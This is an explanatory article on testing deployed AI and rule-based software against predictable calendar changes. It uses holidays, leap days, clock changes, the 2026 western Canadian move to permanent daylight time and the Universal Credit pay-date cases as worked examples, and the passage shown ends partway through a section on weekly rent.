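# Testing deployed AI for predictable calendar changes: holidays, year-ends, clock changes and seasons

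## What calendar-driven shifts are and why they go untested

A calendar-driven shift is a change in a system's inputs, surroundings or rules whose date is predictable. Public holidays, leap days, the switch to and from summer time, fiscal year-ends and the turn of the seasons all cause such changes. They affect both conventional software and trained models. Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as "renew the policy one year after the issue date", while a trained model makes predictions from patterns that a learning algorithm found in past records. Most deployed products combine the two, and a calendar-driven shift can make either part fail.

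### Distribution shift and its forms

Most machine-learning systems learn in batches. Developers fit a model to historical data, so it reflects the world as it was when the data was collected. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) points out that the world then keeps changing. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it processes in use.

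To distinguish the forms of shift, let X be the model's inputs and Y the outcome it predicts. P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(Y) is how often each outcome occurs, and P(Y|X) is the chance of an outcome given a particular input.

- **Changed inputs** (covariate shift). P(X) moves and P(Y|X) stays put. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian, but the contrast and brightness of the picture are new.
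- **Changed outcome rates** (label shift, or prior probability shift). P(Y) moves, while the inputs that go with each outcome look as they did before. Disease is the example in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025): an infected person shows the same features in the new data as in the old, but the share of people infected differs.
- **Changed relation between the two** (concept drift). P(Y|X) moves, so the same input now calls for a different answer. Huyen (2022), in *Lecture 10. Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, mentions flight tickets, which cost more in the holiday season for what is otherwise the same flight.

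Authors don't use the names of these shifts consistently. Webb and colleagues use "prior probability shift" for a change in P(Y|X), while most recent authors use it for a change in P(Y), so it is safer to check which quantity a report is describing. Real dates also bring several kinds of shift at once. In the week before Christmas, an online shop may have different customers and a different rate of fraud, and large late-night orders may suggest fraud less strongly than they did in October.

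### Shifts with a date and shocks without one

A regime is a set of times that share a pattern, such as weekdays, weekends or a holiday week. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026), a study of traffic forecasting, uses the word more broadly, for any condition that groups observations, but it defines its weekend regime by the timestamp alone, as Saturday or Sunday. Calendar regimes are useful because an evaluator can sort next year's days into them today, before any model has run. *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts traffic into free flow, congestion and the transitions between them. Those regimes depend on measured speeds, so an evaluator can't list next year's transitions in advance.

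The dates of calendar-driven shifts are known in advance, unlike those of a shift such as a pandemic. *Validation beyond the random split*, a chapter of a 2026 Stanford course text, refits a seasonal model of US retail sales for each year from 2005, using only earlier data, and plots each year's error. The error stays low in calm years, jumps in the financial crisis of 2008–2009 and jumps much further in 2020–2021, during the pandemic. A forecaster in 2018 could not have put the start or end of the second jump in a test plan, but could have included December, when sales in the same series run about 15% above trend.

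Huyen complains that COVID-19 is cited so often as an example of a shift that people think of shifts as rare accidents, when many are seasonal. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses the term "recurrent drift" for an old pattern that reappears after an interval, such as holiday spending. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) contrasts fraud that rises every Black Friday with fraud that appears overnight after an unexpected policy change.

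Calendar-driven shift is a somewhat wider category than recurrent drift. Webb and colleagues count a drift as inherently predictable when something about it is constant, such as the length of the cycle, because an algorithm might infer the constant from the data. Many changes with known dates don't meet that definition. Moving holidays, such as Easter, Ramadan and Lunar New Year, fall on a different date in the ordinary calendar each year and have no fixed interval in days. A new tax rate may start only once, on a published date that anyone can look up but no algorithm could infer from past sales.

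Webb and colleagues note that the aspects of a drift (when it starts, when it ends, what it changes) can vary independently in how predictable they are. The start of a calendar-driven shift is usually certain but its size is not, which is a good reason to run a test.

The effect usually extends beyond the day itself. People shop before a holiday, travel around it and return goods after it. An event window is the days before, during and after a dated event over which an evaluator measures its effects. Forecasting tools already have to choose how to handle these days. *ARIMA_PLUS* (2025) describes a forecasting system in Google's BigQuery database that lets users enter a holiday's name, its date and the number of days on either side that it affects. The system then estimates a separate effect for each day, such as each of the seven days of Thanksgiving week. According to *Prophet as a Reproducible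 Forecasting Framework* (2026), the open-source tool Prophet instead applies the same effect to every day of a holiday period. If sales surge on the eve and collapse on the day, a single figure doesn't describe either day, and a single error score for the whole window has the same problem.

### Three ways a known date breaks a system

**Code computes the date wrongly.** A routine's fixed rules may assume that every year has 365 days or every day has 24 hours, or the routine may rely on an old copy of the time zone database, the public record of each region's clock rules. Huyen separates such software failures, which could also happen in a product without machine learning, from failures specific to trained models. Huyen cites a review by two Google engineers of 96 breakdowns in a large machine-learning pipeline, 60 of which had causes not directly related to machine learning. An evaluator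 who tests only the model will therefore miss many possible failures.

**People behave differently than they did in the training data.** On a holiday, offices empty and commuters stay home, but a model fitted mostly to ordinary days continues to predict the ordinary pattern. The trained model fails even though the code may be working as written. Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* that holidays recur at irregular intervals, so a model can hardly infer them from past values of the series. Holidays are not always harder to predict, however. In *Short-Term Regional Electricity Demand Forecasting in Argentina Using LSTM Networks* (2025), a neural network's errors were less spread out on holidays than on other days, with almost no extreme errors. The paper's explanation is that demand becomes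 more uniform when factories, shops and schools close. The effect of holidays on error therefore needs to be measured in each system.

**Laws and schedules change around the system.** A tax rule takes effect on 1 January, or a transit agency starts its summer timetable. Webb and colleagues use tax law as their example of a changed relation, because after the change a different set of taxpayer attributes goes with the label "compliant". The outdated part may be a fixed rule, such as an old tax rate typed into the code, or a pattern that a model learned from returns filed under the old law. Editing a line of code will not repair a learned pattern.

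A fault in code can look like a fault in a model. Suppose a lookup table lists a moving holiday on last year's date. The forecaster receives a "holiday" flag on a normal working day and predicts an empty office. The model looks faulty on a monitoring chart, but it responded correctly to a wrong input. Huyen thinks a large percentage of apparent data shifts come from internal errors like this, and cites an estimate by a monitoring company's chief technology officer that human error causes 80% of the drifts his service detects. That figure is one vendor's impression rather than a measurement, but it is still a reason to check the date fields before retraining anything.

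### Why ordinary evaluation misses them

Calendar-driven shifts go untested partly because some people believe the problem is solved. *Handling Concept Drift in Global Time Series Forecasting* (2023) describes recurring drift as easy to handle with ordinary seasonal features, such as an indicator for each month. There is evidence for this in smooth annual cycles, including some of the retail figures below, but the claim is much less convincing for isolated days. Webb and colleagues use the term "blip drift" for a pattern that takes over very briefly, such as the Cyber Monday sale, and report that some researchers doubt whether it counts as drift at all. Developers have designed a number of systems to ignore it. This is defensible for a model that updates continuously and should not relearn its patterns from one unusual day, but it doesn't help the customers who use the system that day.

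The rest of the explanation lies in how evaluators usually build and score tests.

The common way to test a model is with a random split, which means shuffling the records, holding some out and training on the rest. If the records come from many shops, the model may train on half of the receipts from one Christmas Eve and be tested on the other half. In use, it has to make predictions for a Christmas Eve from which it has no receipts. The Stanford chapter measures the general effect using US retail sales data, scoring models by R², the share of variation that a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect. A straight-line trend model scores 0.93 on a random split but 0.45 when it trains on early years and predicts later ones. A model based on recent months drops from 0.91 to 0.38, while one that uses the value from the same month a year earlier drops only from 0.98 to 0.94. The random split therefore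 overstates the performance of some models far more than others, and it hides which ones have captured the annual cycle.

The remedy is a backtest, in which a model predicts a past period using only data available before that period. Datasets often lack the timestamps this requires. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 datasets that researchers commonly use to compare models on tabular data. They judged that 53 might drift over time, but found timestamps suitable for a time-ordered split in only 15. Without timestamps, an evaluator also cannot tell which records fall on holidays.

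A test period shorter than a year leaves out some dates, so it cannot reveal failures on them. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) reviewed its field and found that the typical study tested on four weeks, one for each season. It objects that four weeks invite cherry-picking, that one week seldom represents a season, and that rare but costly conditions mostly fall outside the test. It recommends testing on at least a year. Traffic forecasting has the same problem. According to Wang and colleagues, its two standard datasets cover March to June 2012 in Los Angeles and January to May 2017 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Researchers usually reserve a fifth of each, or about a month, for testing. Neither dataset includes Thanksgiving, Christmas or an autumn clock change. Even a full year includes each annual holiday only once, and three years in four have no leap day.

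**Averages over all days.** Take a model with an error rate of 3% on 355 ordinary days and 30% on 10 holidays. If every day brings the same number of cases, the annual average is

(355 × 3% + 10 × 30%) / 365 ≈ 3.7%.

The model's error rate is ten times as high on ten days of the year, but anyone who sees only the 3.7% average will think it is slightly worse than 3%. Those ten days make up under 3% of the year and produce 22% of the year's errors. An acceptance limit of 5% on the annual average would not catch this, because holiday error would have to reach 76% before the model failed. The result also depends on volume. If each holiday brings three times the usual number of cases, the average over cases rises to 5.1%, and the same model fails the same limit.

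Real forecasts show the same pattern. Kreusel and colleagues tested four time-series foundation models, which are forecasting models trained on many series and applied to new ones without further training. They used nine datasets from energy, transport, traffic and water, with one test year each, and scaled the errors against a simple forecast that repeats the value from a week earlier. Without calendar information, Google's TimesFM-3 had a scaled error of 0.60 on non-holidays, 2.12 on holidays and 0.65 over all days. The other three models' errors were also about three to three and a half times as large on holidays, and their annual averages stayed close to their non-holiday figures.

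An average can also lead a team to pick the wrong set-up. The version of TimesFM-3 with the lowest error over all days (0.626) received the hour and weekday as cyclical signals, plus a holiday flag. The runner-up (0.628) received typical past values for each hour and weekday, and treated holidays as Sundays. On holidays alone, the runner-up's error was much lower, at 1.00 compared with 1.31. A team that chose by the all-days average would reduce overall error by 0.002 but have nearly a third more error on holidays.

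Scoring a model separately on each type of day exposes the problem, but holidays and other unusual days have few past occurrences to test on. *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026) reports a 57-day test on a university building, with 34 workdays, 12 weekend days and 11 holidays. On the 23 non-working days, one version of TimesFM had a slightly smaller average error than XGBoost, a method built from decision trees (21.63 against 21.81 kilowatt-hours). XGBoost was clearly ahead on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily (29.50 against 35.63). A handful of days could decide either ranking, and the paper states that it did not test them for statistical significance.

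The problem is worse for a single annual holiday. Five years of records contain only five Christmases, and because Christmas returns to the same weekday only after five, six or eleven years, the records may include none on the same weekday as the next one. This scarcity affects the model as well as the test. Prophet initially assumes that holiday effects are small and moves away from that assumption as evidence accumulates, which keeps it from overfitting to a rare event. A setting controls the strength of this assumption. In the simplest case, where the year-to-year noise is as large as the effects the setting allows for, one past occurrence moves the estimate halfway from zero to the observed effect, and four move it four-fifths of the way. A forecaster set up this way would tend to underestimate a large new holiday effect in its first years, when there are few past occurrences to reveal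 the error.

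## Failures at leap days, year changes and clock changes

Most of the failures in this section come from ordinary code that applies fixed rules to dates, not from trained models. They still belong in an AI evaluator's plan because models get their dates, ages and schedules from this kind of code, and a model given a wrong age will usually return a normal-looking prediction.

### Adding a year to 29 February

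Programs often need the date one year from now, for example to set when a certificate expires or a policy renews. The obvious method is to keep the day and month and add one to the year, as in this Python fragment:

```python
from datetime import date

issued = date.today()
expires = issued.replace(year=issued.year + 1)
```

If this runs on 28 February 2028, `expires` is 28 February 2029. If it runs a day later, Python tries to create the date 29 February 2029, which doesn't exist, and the program stops with a `ValueError`. The code works on 1,460 of every 1,461 days, so a test suite that uses today's date can pass for years.

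Other methods can produce a wrong date without raising an error. JavaScript's date object rolls 29 February 2029, which doesn't exist, forward to 1 March. Adding 365 days to 29 February 2028 gives 28 February 2029 instead. This method also gives wrong dates for periods that don't start on leap day. For example, a one-year policy issued on 1 March 2027 would end on 29 February 2028, a day early. The right date depends on a law or a contract. A person born on 29 February legally turns 18 on 1 March in England but on 28 February in New Zealand. Testers therefore need to get the expected date from whoever is responsible for the rule. If they check only that the program doesn't crash, the JavaScript version will pass even if the contract requires a different date.

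Microsoft's cloud service Azure had the year-adding bug in 2012. When a new virtual machine started, a small program on it created a one-year security certificate and set the expiry date by adding one to the year. Azure's clocks ran on UTC (Coordinated Universal Time, the world reference time, which never shifts for summer), so leap day began at 4 p.m. on 28 February at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle. From then on, no new virtual machine could create its certificate. The server hosting each one waited 25 minutes, then restarted it and tried again. After three failures, the server reported a hardware fault. Azure's recovery system, which was designed for broken hardware, then restarted that server's virtual machines on healthy servers, where they hit the same bug and spread the failure.

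Microsoft's engineers found the bug in under three hours. The company stopped customers everywhere from managing their services while it prepared a fix. Most of Azure was back by the next morning, but a rushed update disconnected some working machines from the network, and the last problems continued until early on 1 March, about 34 hours after the outage began. Microsoft credited customers of the affected services 33% of that month's bill. Starting one new virtual machine on a test cluster with its clock set to 29 February would have exposed the bug. The machine had to be new because those already running had their certificates and mostly carried on as normal.

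On 29 February 2024, card payment failed at self-service fuel pumps in New Zealand for more than ten hours, leaving drivers unable to buy fuel at unstaffed stations. Public accounts attributed the failure to a leap-year fault in the payment terminals but did not identify the faulty calculation, so it is unclear whether the bug was the same as Azure's. In either case, setting one terminal's date to 29 February and trying to buy fuel would have been an easy test.

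Some code fails instead on 31 December, the 366th day of a leap year, and a test on 29 February would miss the failure. On 31 December 1996, all 660 computers controlling the production lines at two aluminium smelters, one in New Zealand and one in Tasmania, shut down at midnight because their programs had no day 366. Repairs cost more than NZ$1 million. Microsoft's Zune 30 music player froze on 31 December 2008. Its clock software converted a running count of days into a year by repeatedly subtracting a year's worth of days. On day 366 the count was too high for the loop to end but too low for another subtraction, so the loop ran forever. The players recovered 24 hours later, when the date changed.

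### Dates that outgrow their field

Software often stores a date as a count of time units since some starting point, in a field with a fixed number of binary digits. Such a field has a largest value. If the count starts at time *E*, goes up by one every *u* seconds and has *n* binary digits available, the last moment it can hold is

*E* + (2ⁿ − 1) × *u*.

Anyone who knows those three numbers can calculate the failure date. NASA's Deep Impact spacecraft counted tenths of a second from 1 January 2000 in a 32-bit field, which can hold about 4,971 days. Engineers could have calculated before the 2005 launch that the count would run out on 11 August 2013, the day NASA lost contact with the spacecraft.

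The best-known future case is 19 January 2038, when many older systems will reach the highest time they can store. These systems count seconds from the start of 1970 using 31 binary digits. Programs that handle future dates can fail earlier. For example, a lender's software that prints 15-year repayment schedules has had to handle dates beyond the limit since January 2023.

Some overflow dates are harder to spot because a programmer stored the digits of a calendar date as an ordinary number. Microsoft's email server, Exchange, includes a malware scanner that downloads frequent updates. Microsoft numbered each update by its date and time, with two digits each for the year, month, day, hour and minute. The scanner stored the number in a field that could hold values up to 2,147,483,647. An update from the last minute of 2021 would have fit, as 2,112,312,359, but the first update of 2022 was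 number 2,201,010,001, which was too large.

The scanner therefore failed to start on New Year's Day 2022, and Exchange held incoming messages in a queue because it could not scan them. The fault affected organisations that ran their own Exchange servers. Microsoft published a repair script within about a day, but administrators had to run it on each server and then wait for the backlog to clear. Some had already restored delivery by turning off the malware filter, which left their mail less protected. Microsoft kept later updates under the limit by numbering them as if they were dated 33 December 2021.

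A test that only moved the server's clock forward would probably have found nothing, because the oversized number came from the update. The test also needed an update with a 2022 number. Evaluators who plan to change a system's date should list every place it gets dates from, including files that other companies send it.

### Skipped and repeated hours

Clock changes break the assumption that each local time occurs exactly once a day. Q Country FM carried a reminder that Manitoba's clocks would go from 2 a.m. straight to 3 a.m. on 9 March 2025. There was no 2:30 a.m. that day, so a job scheduled for 2:30 might run late or not at all, depending on the scheduler. In autumn the clocks go from 2 a.m. back to 1 a.m., so 1:30 happens twice. The scheduler might then run a 1:30 job twice, and a database that identifies records by local time might overwrite the first 1:30 reading with the second.

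The day of the spring clock change has 23 hours, and the day of the autumn change has 25. This matters for forecasting models, which often take 24 values per day as input, and for any model whose inputs include the value from 24 hours earlier. At 8 a.m. on the Sunday of a spring change, 24 hours earlier was 7 a.m. on Saturday, so the model compares different hours of the morning. The mismatch disappears after a day, which makes it easy to mistake for random error.

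The usual advice is to store times in UTC and convert them to local time only for display. Each region has an offset, the number of hours its local time is ahead of or behind UTC. Vancouver was at UTC−8 in winter and UTC−7 in summer until 2026, so 9 a.m. there was 17:00 UTC in January and 16:00 in July. Storing UTC works well for past events but is risky for future appointments, because the government may change the offset between the booking and the meeting.

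### The time zone database

Computers look up offsets in the time zone database, which a small group of maintainers edits and the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) publishes. Each entry has a name, such as America/Vancouver, and lists the region's past changes and the rule for future ones.

The past entries matter for anyone preparing training data. Under Manitoba's clock law, for example, daylight time ran from the first Sunday in April to the last Sunday in October in 2006, and from the second Sunday in March to the first Sunday in November in every later year. Software that applied the later rule to records from 30 October 2006 would get their times wrong by an hour.

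After the maintainers publish a release, others have to distribute it, and a single computer may hold several copies that update separately. Sneddon (2026), in *Ubuntu refreshes time zone data for Canadian clock changes*, explains that the Linux system Ubuntu keeps its main copy in one package, but some programs read a second copy, which newer versions ship in a separate package. The database program PostgreSQL also has its own copy, which Lane (2026) updated for British Columbia in *Update time zone data files to tzdata release 2026b*. That update also corrected the changeover times for Moldova, which had been using the European Union's times since 2022. A system with the latest rules can therefore still be wrong if the maintainers learned of a change late.

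### Western Canada on 1 November 2026

In 2026 several Canadian regions decided to stop changing their clocks and stay on summer time. They put their clocks forward in March as usual, so a device with old time-zone rules would show the correct time for almost eight months, then be an hour slow from 1 November, when the clocks would normally have gone back.

British Columbia gave the longest notice. The Province of British Columbia's *Adopting permanent daylight saving time* (2026), a news release of 2 March, gave people and businesses eight months to prepare. Alberta's premier had announced a similar plan by 22 April, according to *Canada legislative summary as of 2026-04-22* (2026), a message on the database maintainers' mailing list. Alberta's law came into force on 18 June, and the province would stay at UTC−6 from November, according to the Government of Alberta's *Alberta's new time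 system (ABT)*. According to Sneddon, the Northwest Territories moved permanently to UTC−6 on 21 August.

Manitoba decided much later. In May, another message to the maintainers, *Manitoba DST survey underway* (2026), noted that a public survey would run until the end of August and concluded that the province's clocks would probably still go back in November. On 17 September, mySteinbach's *Manitoba will move to permanent daylight saving time* reported that the government had decided not to put them back. Parts of northwestern Ontario followed on 13 October to stay aligned with Manitoba, according to The Weather Network's *Parts of northwestern Ontario moving to permanent daylight time in November* (2026).

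| Region | Decision | Days before 1 November | Offset from 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of British Columbia | Announced 2 March | 244 | UTC−7 |
| Alberta | In force 18 June | 136 | UTC−6 |
| Northwest Territories | In force 21 August | 72 | UTC−6 |
| Manitoba | Announced 17 September | 45 | UTC−5 |
| Parts of northwestern Ontario | Announced 13 October | 19 | UTC−5 |

Even knowing the province was not enough to determine the correct time. In March, British Columbia expected the south-eastern towns of Cranbrook and Golden to keep changing their clocks along with Alberta. By September, after Alberta's decision, the Province of British Columbia's *B.C.'s new time zone (Pacific time)* (2026) listed Cranbrook as staying at UTC−6 all year and Golden as putting its clocks back one last time on 1 November, then staying at UTC−7. A developer who blocked the autumn change throughout British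 Columbia would have made Golden's clocks wrong.

The maintainers published British Columbia's new rule early, in April, to give developers time to test it. *2026b release of tz code and data available* (2026) warned that the rule would probably cause problems in software that relies on the database, because a widely used companion collection of regional names and formats could not yet handle it. To limit these problems, IANA's *Time Zone Database Release 2026b* (2026) temporarily recorded the change as happening on 1 November, although it had legally taken effect on 9 March. On 23 October, MobileSyrup's *Your phone could show the wrong time thanks to DST changes* (2026) reported Google's warning that some phones could show the wrong time.

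Some of Google's own smart-home products went wrong anyway. On 2 November, *Some older Google Home smart clocks can't tell the correct time* (Mehta, 2026) reported that Lenovo smart clocks, which run Google's software, were an hour slow in Alberta, British Columbia and Manitoba. A day later, *Smart homes are in disarray after daylight saving time baffles Google Nest* (McNeal, 2026) described the same fault in Nest Hub displays and Nest Learning Thermostats. Alarms rang an hour late, some people were late for work, and others woke up in cold homes because the heating had not come on. Google had announced a fix by 6 November, according to *Google fixes daylight saving time bug affecting smart home devices* (Keverenge, 2026), so the fault lasted up to five days. Google said a "small subset" of devices was affected but gave no figure. The press accounts rely mostly on Reddit complaints, which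 can't show how common the fault was.

Google did not publish a cause. The devices were most likely using old clock rules, since they moved by exactly an hour on exactly the date in those rules. Reddit posts that Mehta cited also support this explanation. Owners of the Lenovo clocks wrote that the voice assistant gave the correct time while the display on the same clock was wrong. A factory reset didn't help, but changing the clock's home address to another region with the right time did. The assistant and the display were evidently using different rules, so a tester who only asked the clock for the time would have missed the fault. Mehta also found that smart displays had shown the wrong time after similar changes in Jordan in 2022 and Mexico in 2023, and that those faults took months to resolve, so tests should already have covered this kind of change.

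The Nest Learning Thermostat learns a heating schedule from how people adjust the temperature. The thermostat followed its schedule, but its clock was wrong. Nothing in the reports suggests that the learning failed.

Calendars had the opposite problem. Google's *Fix Calendar events for Canadian daylight saving time* gives the example of a team that booked a room in May for 9 a.m. on 4 November. The booking later appeared at 10 a.m. In Vancouver the arithmetic would go as follows:

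1. Under the old rules, 9 a.m. in November was at UTC−8, so the calendar saved the booking as 17:00 UTC.
2. Google then updated its clock rules, which put Vancouver at UTC−7 in November.
3. The calendar converted 17:00 UTC back to local time under the new rules and showed 10 a.m.

Installing the new rules corrects a slow clock, but it also moves every appointment that the calendar saved under the old ones. Google planned to move most affected events back automatically in October, except recurring events with individual changes. But if a second team had meanwhile booked the same room for 9 a.m. under the new rules, the room's calendar might decline the first team's corrected booking.

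An ordinary user found a related fault almost four months before the clock change. *Calendly Incorrectly Schedules British Columbia Appointments After November 1, 2026* (timstringer, 2026), posted on 8 July, describes a test meeting booked for 9 a.m. on 6 November through the scheduling service Calendly. The booking page showed 9 a.m., but the event arrived in Google Calendar at 10 a.m. Calendly still grouped British Columbia with the US Pacific coast, where clocks would go back, while Google Calendar already had the province's new rule. Each product applied its own rules consistently, so the fault appeared only when an appointment passed from one to the other.

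This test takes almost no effort, and an evaluator can run it on any system as soon as a government announces a change. The evaluator has each component that handles time convert 9 a.m. on 2 November 2026 in Vancouver to UTC. The answer should be 16:00, and a component that gives 17:00 is using the old rules. The evaluator should also test a meeting saved before the update, and the same conversion for Golden, where clocks still go back but the right answer is also 16:00. On the devices themselves, the evaluator should set an alarm and wait for it to ring, since a correct spoken answer proved little in the Lenovo case.

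### When a model receives the wrong date

The incidents described so far were visible, because a pump rejected a card or a clock showed a different time from a phone. An error can last much longer when the wrong date goes into a prediction.

In early 2000 the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, was using a computer to estimate, from each pregnant woman's age and blood-test results, her chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The chance based on age alone is roughly 1 in 900 at 30 and 1 in 100 at 40, and the blood results raise or lower it. A woman whose final figure is above a cut-off, commonly around 1 in 250, can have a further test that gives a definite answer. A 40-year-old whose blood results leave her chance unchanged should get a result of 1 in 100 and be offered the further test, but if the computer has her age as 30, she will get a result of 1 in 900 and won't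 be offered it.

After the change to the year 2000, the hospital's system calculated mothers' ages wrongly. The checks before the new year had missed the fault, and nobody found it until 24 May. By then 154 women had received incorrect risk results. Four women had babies with Down's syndrome after the hospital told them they were at low risk, and the wrong results also led to two abortions.

The fault was in the age supplied to the formula that combined age and blood results, not in the formula itself. The formula returned a plausible figure for a woman of the wrong age, which helps explain why the fault lasted almost five months, while the Exchange failure was obvious within hours. Testers could have run the same women's records through the system twice, with the date set first to late December 1999 and then to early January 2000. A woman's age hardly changes in a week, so any large change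 in her calculated risk would have pointed to the date calculation.

The same comparison works for a modern model that uses a customer's age, the days since a last payment or the local hour. It helps to record those inputs as well as the prediction, because a wrong input may barely change the prediction in one case and change it a lot in the next. Testers should also look for missing values, because many systems catch an error like the Python one above and replace the failed date with a blank or an average. A leap-day crash can then reach the model as an ordinary-looking number.

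Retraining can make a clock fault worse. Suppose an electricity forecasting model in Vancouver received local hours based on old clock rules after 1 November 2026. It would forecast the morning peak an hour late. Retraining it on the new data would teach it to place the peak at the wrong labelled hour, and its forecasts would shift again once somebody corrected the clock. Language models can also make mistakes in date arithmetic, which need separate tests.

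## Failures at pay dates, month-ends and fiscal year-ends

Software can get every date right and still put a payment in the wrong period. Governments and businesses add up money by the month, quarter or year, while wages, rent and sales often follow a cycle of weeks or working days. The best-documented failures come from software that follows fixed rules. Trained models can have the same problem when they use period totals as inputs. Companies have begun to test language models on month-end bookkeeping.

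### Two wages in one month

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, including many who have jobs. A computer calculates each award monthly using fixed rules, not a trained model. Each claimant has their own monthly assessment period, which begins on the date of the claim. Employers report wages to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), and the computer reduces the award according to the wages received during that period.

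Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, claimed on 31 August 2017, so each of her assessment periods began on the last day of a month. Her employer paid her £472 on the last working day of the month. If the month ended on a working day, her wage fell on the first day of a new period. If it ended on a weekend or bank holiday, her wage fell in the old period, so that period often contained two wages.

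The judgment in the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) gives the figures needed to follow the calculation. Johnson's maximum award was £953.85. She could earn a work allowance of £192 in each period without losing any benefit, and then lost 63p for every further pound:

award = £953.85 − 0.63 × (wages − £192)

With no wages, she received the maximum. At Easter 2018 her March wage came on Thursday 29 March, because Good Friday and a Saturday followed. The formula gives these awards, rounded to the nearest pound:

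| Assessment period | Wages that arrived | Award | Award with one wage per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February to 30 March | £944 (28 February and 29 March) | £480 | £777 |
| 31 March to 29 April | None | £954 | £777 |
| Total | £944 | £1,434 | £1,555 |

Johnson earned the same amount either way but lost £121, because she had no wages in the later period to set the work allowance against. A claimant with her dates had four periods without wages in 2018, which would cost £484 over the year. Johnson put the loss at about £500.

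The timing also made budgeting hard. Universal Credit arrives about a week after the period ends, so Johnson had £952 to live on in April, made up of her March wage and the £480 award. In May she had £1,426. With one wage in each period, she would have had £1,249 in both months. Erin Barrett, a healthcare assistant with the same problem, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent. Claire Woods took a secretarial job at a livestock auction instead of pursuing a career in the health service, which paid its staff on the last working day of the month.

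### The court case and the cost of an exception

Johnson, Barrett, Woods and a fourth mother, Katie Stewart, took the government to court. In 2019 a lower court held that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had misread its own regulation. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the regulation required DWP to count wages when they arrived, partly because an automated system with millions of claims needs simple inputs. But the three judges agreed that DWP had acted irrationally by making no exception for monthly wages paid on a different date because of a weekend or bank holiday. In English law, that meant no reasonable minister would have made the same choice.

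DWP had argued that an exception would require it to rebuild the calculator. One official said a rebuild to allow changes to assessment periods would cost at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. Another said solving the problem would cost at least about £7.35 million, not counting savings lost to delay. Correcting a case by hand would take about an hour and a half.

Lady Justice Rose, who wrote the main judgment, did not accept that the computer program could not be changed. DWP had already added other exceptions to the scheme. The program could recognise a claimant whose pay date coincided with the end of an assessment period and move the second wage into the next period. She also pointed out that the problem was entirely predictable, since anyone can work out years ahead which months end on a weekend or bank holiday.

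DWP's planners had considered the calendar's effect only on the payments that Universal Credit would make. A 2012 workshop estimated that weekends and bank holidays would affect 30 million of these a year, and recommended paying them early. The planning documents before the court contained no evidence that anyone had warned the minister about wages paid early.

A simple test could have exposed the fault before launch. The tester calculates a year of awards for one person with a fixed monthly wage, repeats this for every possible claim date, and compares the totals, which should be nearly equal. Woods's sister provided a real comparison, since her assessment periods began on the 15th and she didn't have the problem.

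The test data also need to reflect how employers report early wages. In its guidance, HMRC told employers who paid early because of a bank holiday to report the usual pay date. Following this guidance would have prevented some of the errors, so a test using data in which every employer followed it would have missed those errors.

### An incomplete fix

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) set out a new power to move a monthly wage to a different assessment period. It estimated that less than 1% of working claimants were affected. The Court of Appeal had mentioned a possible 85,000 people, or about 2.6% of the working households the government expected to claim once the benefit was fully in place. On either estimate, average accuracy would have looked good, although the errors hit the same people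 several times a year.

In the Social Security Advisory Committee's *Minutes of the meeting held on 7 October 2020* (2020), DWP officials said that staff would make the corrections by hand at first. The power would apply from 16 November and not cover earlier awards. One claimant had to go to a tribunal over awards from 2020. In the Upper Tribunal's *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), the judge set aside four of DWP's 2020 decisions as unlawful.

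DWP automated the detection of double wages in August 2021. In October 2022 the welfare rights specialist Claire Hall reported in *UC, wages and monthly assessment periods now* that the system still missed some claimants, a few of them repeatedly, and that staff still seemed to make the corrections by hand. According to the minister's letter (Timms, 2025), an MP raised a similar case in June 2025, in which a health worker's changing pay dates often left her family without a payment.

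By April 2026 the system was correcting most cases automatically, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2026). It missed a "small number", usually because pay was irregular or employers reported it differently. In the latest answer, dated 30 November, UK Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2026) says DWP has automated identification and correction "where possible". Neither answer gives a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how well the fix works.

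The start of 2027 offers a hard test. A claimant with Johnson's dates will receive wages on 31 December, 29 January, 26 February and 31 March:

| Assessment period | Wages that arrive |
|---|---|
| 31 December to 30 January | 31 December and 29 January |
| 31 January to 27 February | 26 February |
| 28 February to 30 March | None |

Moving the January wage forward by one period leaves two wages in the February period, so the system also has to move the February wage. A program that only compares neighbouring periods could therefore fail. Officials had described similar patterns to the advisory committee in 2020, so a tester had reason to include one in the tests.

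The new power covers only people whose employers pay them once per calendar month. Someone paid every four weeks has 13 paydays a year, so one of the 12 assessment periods will contain two. DWP told the committee that these claimants do not lose a work allowance, because every period contains at least one wage. Their awards still fluctuate, and some also face a problem with the benefit cap, which limits total benefits but exempts people whose monthly earnings are high enough. Hall explains that someone who works 16 hours a week at the national living wage earns enough over the year, but their four-weekly wage falls just short of the monthly threshold in 11 periods out of 12. In 2021 the Court of Appeal declined to call this irrational, because it saw a real mismatch between the pay cycle and the monthly design. A tester who reported only departures from the law would therefore miss this problem.

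### Years with 53 rent payments

Universal Credit has a separate problem with weekly rent. The computer converts it to a monthly amount by multiplying by 52 and dividing by 12. A tenant who pays £120 a week gets £520 a month towards rent, or £6,240 a year, which covers exactly 52 payments. But 52 weeks make only 364 days. The leftover days add up, so every five or six years the tenant owes a 53rd payment that the award doesn't cover.

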